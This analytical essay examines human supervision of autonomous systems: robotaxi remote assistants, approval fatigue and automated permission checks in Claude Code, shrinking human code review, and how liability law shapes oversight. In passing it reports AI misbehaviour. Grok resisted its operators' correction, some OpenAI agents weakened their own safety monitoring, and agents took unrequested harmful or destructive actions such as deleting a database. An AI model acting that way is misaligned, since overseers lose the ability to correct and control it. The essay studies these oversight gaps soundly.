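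An AI agent can spend more time waiting for its supervisor to notice requests than the supervisor spends answering them. Suppose an agent has 20 minutes of work to do and asks for approval 30 times. If the supervisor takes an average of two minutes to notice each request and ten seconds to answer it, the task takes 85 minutes, though the supervisor spends only five of them on approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduces a way to avoid most such requests in the company's programming agent, says the main drawback of asking is that users can't start a large task and walk away. *When Agents Act Unwatched* treats less step-by-step supervision as part of what the customer is buying.

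### Forty-three robotaxis to an assistant

The world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). These cars have no driver, but companies employ remote assistants to help them when they get stuck.

Waymo, the leading American operator, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles on the road per assistant is probably lower, because some vehicles are always parked or charging. Waymo's cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is at most about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. If an assistant costs $30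 an hour, that is at most about 88 cents a ride.

At that assumed wage, Waymo has already saved most of what it can by removing people. Halving the number of assistants would save another 44 cents a ride, and doubling it would add 88 cents to the cost. These amounts are small compared with the cost of a driver, but they matter to a company that competes on fares.

The assistants answer questions that a car sends when it is unsure, and the car can use or reject their advice. They don't watch the cars. Only Waymo's event response team, which deals with crashes and is based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). An assistant is not "on the loop" in the usual sense, because the car decides when a person gets involved, and a car that misreads a scene with high confidence won't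 request help.

A car may also follow bad advice. American accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, includes the case. The office questioned seven companies, all of which said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

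The companies' answers varied on almost everything else. Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. The average one-way message delay ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit. But every company refused to disclose how often its assistants intervene. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether one assistant for 43 cars has too little to do or too much. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

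### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the requests came in so fast that a backlog formed, and that the delayed replies added to the congestion.

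At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, in its account of a later city hearing. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge had also slowed its hotline for first responders.

A low staffing ratio works only if cars need help at different times. Suppose a fleet makes 40 requests a minute and each takes a minute to answer. If the requests are independent, about 40 assistants are busy on average, give or take 6, and a staff of 70 is almost always enough. If a power cut triples the requests to 120 a minute, the 70 assistants fall behind by 50 requests every minute. After ten minutes, 500 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about seven minutes. Avoiding the backlog would take 50 more assistants, who would have nothing to do on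 an ordinary day. Waymo hasn't published its request rates, but any company that staffs for normal demand has this problem.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Engineers could prove that a car always stops safely when it is unsure, and every car could have met that specification during the power cut. If the proof modelled only one car and an assistant who is always free, it would not cover the queue or the ambulance.

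Some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. At the hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the industry relies too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles. Firefighters and police officers, whom the city pays, had taken on part of the work of supervision.

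### How users of AI agents give up approvals

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before running each command or changing a file. Users could turn these requests off, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that they did so more often as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

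Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and watching may be a better use of their attention. But someone who has turned off approvals can only stop a bad step by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. The difference may also partly reflect who stays, since people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

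Users can interrupt an agent for reasons other than safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures therefore show that users stayed involved, but not that they would have caught a dangerous action.

Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool such as a web search or a payment service) made by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. About 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.

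Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97 per cent of permission requests by August 2026. A perfect reviewer would do the same if only 3 per cent of the commands were bad, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Stronger evidence of carelessness is that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off, and about 5 per cent of active command-line users had created a rule that allowed any command. However, users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that the agent presented. They may have found a plan easier to judge than a single command, or more worth the effort.

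Anthropic then stopped asking for approval by default on its plans for individuals and teams. A classifier, a separate AI check, now reviews each action, allows those it rates as safe and blocks risky ones. Among business customers, people who used this mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes, although the most active programmers may also have been the most likely to switch. Like the broker that Metere describes, the classifier can approve an action without a person seeing the request.

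Outsiders usually can't tell where a person still has to approve an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described the agent's access to tools, but only six clearly described where the checkpoints were, and only two how to recover from a wrong action. Companies may have controls that they don't describe in public, but the sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail, so ordinary product documentation may reveal even less.

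### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The firm measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

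The firm reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. To measure how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. They estimate that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether AI caused it.

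Reviewing did not keep pace. The firm's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviews also became thinner, as the share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. For every 100 pull requests before the order, these percentages imply the following:

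| Pull requests | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| total | 100 | 310 |
| with any human review | 89 | 211 |
| with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| with no human review | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more code than before, but the number of changes with no human review had also grown about ninefold. A firm that counted only its reviewers' activity would have concluded that human oversight had increased.

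Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers were an adequate replacement, or the reviews that disappeared had never caught much. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Reverts don't reflect faults that nobody has found, and people who look at less code may find fewer reasons to undo a change. The study also has no data on security incidents or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

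The firm was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on AI spending, so its experience may not be typical. But public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The human review rate stayed at about 80 per cent for changes with no trace of AI, but fell below 30 per cent for developers who ran fleets of agents. Those developers' rate had been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so they were already working with less review than others.

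Some companies have given up human review on principle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that one of them, StrongDM, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In the same study's survey, developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up.

### What stopped AI systems that caused harm

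Reverts record small failures. For larger ones, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Perez, a law professor, wanted to know what, if anything, had stopped the system in each case.

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez then dropped 187 of these because AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

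| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| nothing | 972 |
| a decision by a private organisation, such as the developer | 76 |
| an order from an agency or other part of government | 58 |
| a court order | 41 |
| a platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| a technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents. Technical cutoffs, the kind of mechanism that formal verification handles best, made up only 32 of the 241 stops. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is over as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping centre and continued its patrol. Perez counts this as no stop, even though the centre took its robots out of service within days.

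The models also classified whether someone could have stopped the system. They classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, a means of stopping it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez attributes its absence to a lack of legal or institutional authority in 506 incidents and a lack of technology in 126.

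The pattern was reversed for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. The sample is small, but it is more relevant to drones and AI agents than the full set of cases, which consists largely of harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. The overall figure also depends on Perez's rule of classifying harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap. Someone who thought the main problem was the lack of a reliable filter would classify many of those cases as technical.

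The coding is uncertain too. The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed in advance and personally decided the cases involving agents or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The models can therefore make the same mistake, but the 24 cases were chosen mostly for their difficulty, so their error rate doesn't apply to the whole set.

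A more serious limit is that successful stops rarely make the news. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems start to go wrong and people stop 800 of them in time. If the database includes all 200 failures but only 50 of the successes, it will show no stop in 80 per cent of incidents (200 of 250), even though people stopped 80 per cent of the systems. Perez acknowledges this bias, but nobody knows how large it is. The study is therefore good evidence about how harmful systems stop when they do, but not about how often supervision works.

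Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Such cases may be becoming more common. The record ends in May 2026, and in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

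### When removing the supervisor helps

Cutting supervision can also make a system safer if the supervisor was doing the job badly. Before changing the default, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

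The overlap between the two is even less flattering to the human reviewers:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the software would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the software alone. The testers refused only 5 per cent of the commands that the software missed, so they were an even weaker backup than their overall score suggests. However, they had no stake in the code, and someone working on their own project might be more careful. Anthropic also designed and published the comparison, and it sells more of its product if people leave the agent running.

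The company found a similar pattern in data from real use. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, and a model did the grading, so the difference may not be entirely due to the check.

The alternative to the automated check is often no check. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards turning off every safeguard. At a company like this, replacing human approval with the automated check probably increases safety, even though it reduces human control in the strict sense.

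Robotaxi companies make a similar argument about drivers, promising fewer road deaths because software doesn't make human errors. If driverless fleets crash less often than human drivers in similar conditions, there is a strong reason not to put a person back behind the wheel. But a fleet's crash rate depends on its remote assistants as well as its software. As long as companies keep the number of interventions secret, a low crash rate can't show that the assistants are unnecessary.

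Customers also pay for control. When Anthropic changed the default for individuals and teams, it initially left the automated check optional for large organisations so their administrators had time to review it. Administrators can turn the check off or add rules that forbid the agent from taking certain actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A firm could similarly have people approve plans, which users often reject, and leave individual commands to software.

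This division of labour still leaves some difficult decisions to people. After the automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval again. By then the user may not have looked at a command for hours, and has to judge the ones the software flagged as most suspicious. Bainbridge described the same problem in operators who take over a plant only when the automation fails.

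## Liability law and the incentives it gives operators

A deployer that dismisses a supervisor saves the wages at once. Liability law determines whether it also pays for any accidents that follow, using three main kinds of rule. Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. Under product liability, manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings.

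### When a supervisor is worth the wages

Suppose a firm's machines have 2 accidents per 100,000 hours when nobody supervises them, and each accident does $5 million of harm. The expected harm is 2/100,000 × $5 million, or $100 an hour. A capable supervisor costs $30 an hour and cuts the rate to 1 per 100,000 hours, which prevents $50 of harm an hour. Supervision is clearly worthwhile for society, but the firm compares only the costs it pays itself:

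| Share of the harm the firm pays | Hourly cost without a supervisor | Hourly cost with a capable supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| all | $100 | $50 + $30 = $80 |
| 60 per cent | $60 | $30 + $30 = $60 |
| half | $50 | $25 + $30 = $55 |

A firm hires the supervisor only if it has to pay for more than 60 per cent of the harm. A small firm can fall below that share even under strict liability, because a company with $2 million in assets can pay at most 40 per cent of a $5 million claim.

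Suppose the firm hires someone who has neither the time nor the means to prevent an accident. The accident rate stays at 2 per 100,000 hours, but if that person's presence shifts 80 per cent of the blame off the firm, its bill for accidents falls from $100 an hour to $20. The firm saves $80 an hour, or $50 after wages. A capable supervisor who shifted no blame would save a fully liable firm only $20 an hour after wages.

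If a capable supervisor shifted the same 80 per cent of accident costs away from the firm, the firm would pay $10 an hour for accidents instead of $20. Giving the supervisor real power would therefore save the firm $10 an hour, although it would prevent $50 of harm an hour. If this required spending $15 an hour on better training or fewer machines per person, the firm would leave the supervisor powerless.

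Employers normally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so a firm can't usually escape a civil claim by blaming its own staff. Shifting blame works better when the person supervising the system is a customer, a contractor or another company's employee, or when the penalty is criminal.

Negligence law gives firms more reason than strict liability does to hire a supervisor for show. A court that knew all these figures would find a firm without a supervisor negligent, because it skipped a $30 precaution that would have prevented $50 of harm. But courts rarely know such figures. A firm can easily prove that someone was on duty, while an injured person may struggle to prove that the supervisor could never have helped.

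### Pilots and their autopilots

Aviation has the longest record of lawsuits over automation. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traces American autopilot cases back to the 1950s and finds that responsibility stayed with pilots and airlines even as machines took over more of the flying. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Courts have generally upheld that responsibility whether the pilot used the autopilot, ignored it, misused it or acted on false information from it.

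In *Klein v. United States*, a small aeroplane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet. The court blamed the pilot, partly for not switching on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*, the claimants argued that the crew had turned off the autopilot by accident because its switch had no guard. The claim against the manufacturer failed because the equipment manual warned of the danger, although the warning did not physically prevent anyone from knocking the switch.

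Manufacturers sometimes lose lawsuits over autopilots. An appeal court upheld a verdict against Piper Aircraft after evidence showed that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned when the pilot needed to disengage it. Fire often destroys such evidence in a crash. Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that claimants now very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers. This is expert opinion, not a count of cases, and it doesn't show how many autopilots were at fault. Elish and Hwang call an operator who bears responsibility for a whole system a "liability sponge".

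American certification rules require that a pilot, unlike the powerless supervisor, be able to quickly disengage or overpower the autopilot. The aircraft must also remain safe if the pilot takes three seconds to start correcting a malfunction in cruise, or one second on approach. Elish and Hwang know of no studies that support these times. *The sensor autonomous technology and aviation litigation* (2018), by the Canadian law firm BLG, asks how courts should assign blame if the aircraft has no crew, or if learning software interferes with the override. Treating the pilot as the final authority is hard to justify without a working override.

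In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the wider pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. It crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board, less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

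The pilots made the fatal error, but American news reports concentrated on it and gave little space to the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on that model, or to controls that didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The two junior pilots also had little practice flying by hand, because they had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its software. The technician had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain. Elish contrasts this with accidents where the operators knew something was wrong, so it was easier to say they should have fixed it.

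Elish studies public blame, not court judgments, so the concept doesn't establish who pays damages. Blame may still affect who pays, because people who believe an accident was their own fault are less likely to sue. Automation has made flying much safer overall, and Elish's objection is to how people assign responsibility when it fails.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was alone in the car. The full report by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras:

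| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 s | software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 s | software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert |
| 1 s | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 s | alarm sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

Before the emergency, the software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

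Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could manage about 9. When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. By the formula v²/2b, it needed about 27 metres to stop at Uber's limit and about 21 at full braking. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even immediate full braking might not have prevented the collision, but the car would have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed.

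Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Volvo later ran 20 simulations, and the crash didn't happen in 17 of them, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

Vasquez had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that this ranking makes little sense because loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips around the test route.

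Uber and Vasquez also faced unequal legal consequences. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer said that by sending her out without a second employee, Uber had ensured that a crash would eventually happen.

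The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had working brakes. If she needed one second to react and then braked fully, she had to notice Herzberg about two seconds before the impact to stop in time. Herzberg appears in the video at about that moment, and the investigators judged that visibility at the site was considerably better than in the video. An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death or made the collision much less severe, so some of the blame on Vasquez was fair. But Uber had designed a system that relied on the driver in an emergency and didn't alert her when one began, and no prosecutor asked a court to judge that decision.

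Under civil law, Uber couldn't shift the cost to its employee, and it did change the car's software, which now keeps an object's history when the object's classification changes and brakes as hard as it is allowed to even when braking can only lessen the impact. The settlement may have contributed to these changes, but so may the publicity, the investigation and the governor's ban on further tests in Arizona.

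### A jury divides the blame

A manufacturer doesn't employ the drivers who own its cars, so it can save money by blaming them for a crash. Tesla tried to blame the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

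In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash, according to Carscoops. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as Tesla's share of their losses, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had already settled and that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. The jury decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

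The case is now on appeal. Tesla argues that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict or at least cap punitive damages at the same multiple, which they say Florida law requires. Their main argument, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report, is that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society.

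The punitive damages greatly change the incentive. If $42.6 million is 33 per cent of the compensatory damages, those damages total about $129 million. Without punitive damages, Tesla would bear a third of the harm even if it lost every such case, and a firm in that position would not hire the supervisor in the earlier example. With the full award, Tesla pays $242.6 million, or nearly 1.9 times the total loss. With a cap, it would pay $170.4 million, or about 1.3 times the loss.

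The $200 million looks excessive only if manufacturers pay after every crash to which their designs contribute. Carscoops notes that Tesla has often won or settled such lawsuits. A company would bear 60 per cent of the harm on average if it lost on the scale of this verdict in about a third of cases, or in nearly half of them with the cap. Nobody has published figures on how often manufacturers avoid paying, so it is hard to say whether $200 million is too much.

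The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held partly liable even when the driver is obviously at fault. In *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems* (Brill, Bliss and colleagues, 2016), the organiser of a human-factors panel had already argued that designers who don't restrain foreseeable unsafe behaviour expose their employers to lawsuits. This risk gives carmakers a reason to monitor the driver's attention and limit where the system works.

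Manufacturers may also respond to liability by holding back a product. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) concludes that carmakers are right to worry about liability, and describes their concerns as one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment. Delay would lead to more deaths if the delayed cars were safer than human drivers. This argument against delay is weaker for a system that depends on a human driver and makes that driver less attentive.

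### When overriding the machine is the legal risk

Liability can also discourage a capable supervisor from using their judgement. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, consider what will happen once software diagnoses some diseases better than people do. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with accepted professional practice. If following the software becomes accepted practice, a doctor who overrides it and is wrong will be much easier to sue than one who follows it and is wrong.

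Suppose a doctor disagrees with the software about a patient and thinks their own diagnosis has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the software's has a 40 per cent chance. Overriding the software is better for the patient. But a doctor who overrides it has a 40 per cent chance of making an error they will have to defend in court, while one who follows it has a 60 per cent chance of making an error that the law may excuse. A doctor who worries mainly about lawsuits will follow the software.

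Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to respond by employing fewer human diagnosticians. Fewer doctors would then have the skill to check the machine or to produce the new diagnoses needed to train it. Froomkin and colleagues suggest changing the law to require meaningful participation by doctors. Their prediction concerns a standard of care that courts have yet to adopt generally, but *Klein* shows that a court can fault someone for not using a machine.

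*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no comparable protection. The participants read short scenarios and didn't deliberate as a jury would, but doctors who heard of these results would have little legal reason to reject an AI's advice.

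Fear of lawsuits can also make supervision worse by changing how machines are designed. Bliss, a specialist on the 2016 panel, says manufacturers worried about their duty to warn tend to add warnings even when a real problem is unlikely. Tyre-pressure lights that come on because of cold weather are an example. The manufacturer can point to every alarm in court, but operators who hear many false alarms learn to ignore them. The same could happen with AI agents if vendors add approval requests mainly so they can later say the customer agreed.

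In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what that person's role is. A person needs time, information and authority to correct errors, but none of these just to be someone who can be held accountable, although the rule requiring a human may read the same in both cases. They advise lawmakers to state the role and then regulate the whole system so that the person can perform it.

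### Moving the bill to someone who can act on it

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in moving responsibility away from the user. A company must be authorised before its vehicle can legally count as self-driving, and it then answers to regulators for how the vehicle drives. While the system is engaged, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, though they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government did not plan to bring it fully into force until the second half of 2027.

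The user is immune from liability until the car asks them to take over and the time for doing so runs out. A short transition period would therefore recreate the moral crumple zone at the most dangerous moment of the journey. Regulators will need to make the period long enough for the slowest drivers, not just the average one.

Britain handles compensation under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When a self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. This leaves investigating the software to the insurer, which has the money and motive to do it, rather than to the victim.

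The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they took reasonable care. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if the product breaches mandatory safety rules. A contribution to the harm by a third party, such as an operator, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. When the victim is a bystander, this rule removes much of the manufacturer's financial benefit from having a supervisor who can't control the system.

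*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the directive among the laws that providers of AI agents must comply with. But the directive mainly targets manufacturers, while the deployer decides how many supervisors to employ. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, including claims against deployers, but *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) notes that the EU has withdrawn it. Claims over poor supervision therefore still depend largely on national law. The EU has also delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Until those duties apply, victims can't use a breach of them to establish a defect.

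American proposals would shift liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. This would leave more of the risk with the professional, who can read the documentation but can't change the software. Either bill will lapse if it is still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

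Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Medsker and Virmani make a case for such a rule, arguing that an AI agent's decision to delete a live database results from permissions people defined and a deployment people authorised. They also warn that many systems sold as autonomous rely on hidden workers to correct mistakes, and that these workers may be exposed to liability. In Florida, a bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance manufacturers stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

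Some insurers are reducing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A wealthy deployer without cover pays for its own accidents, so it has a strong reason to prevent them. A deployer with few assets can go bankrupt instead, which leaves the victim with little compensation and the deployer with a weak incentive to prevent accidents. Compulsory insurance avoids this, but only if the premium depends on the quality of supervision. In the earlier example, an insurer could offer up to $50 an hour off the premium for a capable supervisor, and any discount above $30 would make the supervisor worth hiring. To avoid giving the discount for a powerless supervisor, the insurer could ask how many planted errors the supervisor catches.

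### A proof in court

A manufacturer could try to use a formal proof to show that its product was not defective, or that it had taken reasonable care. The proof would be most useful against a specific allegation, such as that a drone's software received a stop order and did not act on it. If the proof covers the software that was running and the proof's assumptions held, the court can rule out that explanation and look for another.

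A formal proof would be much less useful where the specification itself is the problem. Uber's engineers could have proved that in every emergency of the relevant kind, the car suppressed braking for one second and then sounded an alarm. The proof would have been correct, and a lawyer for Herzberg's family could have used it as evidence that Uber had deliberately chosen this behaviour.

Mobileye's engineers made the best-known argument for using formal rules to assign blame when they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017 as a mathematical version of common-sense judgements about who causes a crash. Under this model, a self-driving car that keeps the required gap and responds properly should never be at fault. Such a rule would be predictable and would reward companies for verifying their software. Koopman and Widen (2023), in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle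 Safety*, prefer to ask whether the car drove as a reasonable human driver would have. A court could apply that test without examining the code or accepting the manufacturer's definition of fault, which makes it fairer to victims, even if its results are harder to predict.

Elish's account of certification shows how a proof could make human control worse. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the aircraft still crashes, then under those rules only the pilot can have failed. A proof that a car always sounds its alarm seven seconds before a handover could likewise mean that a driver who needed nine seconds is counted as having failed. Courts could reduce this risk by requiring evidence that ordinary drivers can do what the proof assumes they can.

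A machine's records can show whether the assumptions behind its proof held in a particular accident. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that the detailed logs of modern machines often allow courts to infer who was at fault, much as the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") allows them to infer negligence from the nature of an accident. A log might show that a drone braked at 4 metres per second squared when its proof assumed 5. If the customer had overloaded the drone against clear instructions, the manufacturer would have a good defence. If the load was ordinary, the log would show that the manufacturer's proof assumed stronger braking than the drone achieved in normal use.

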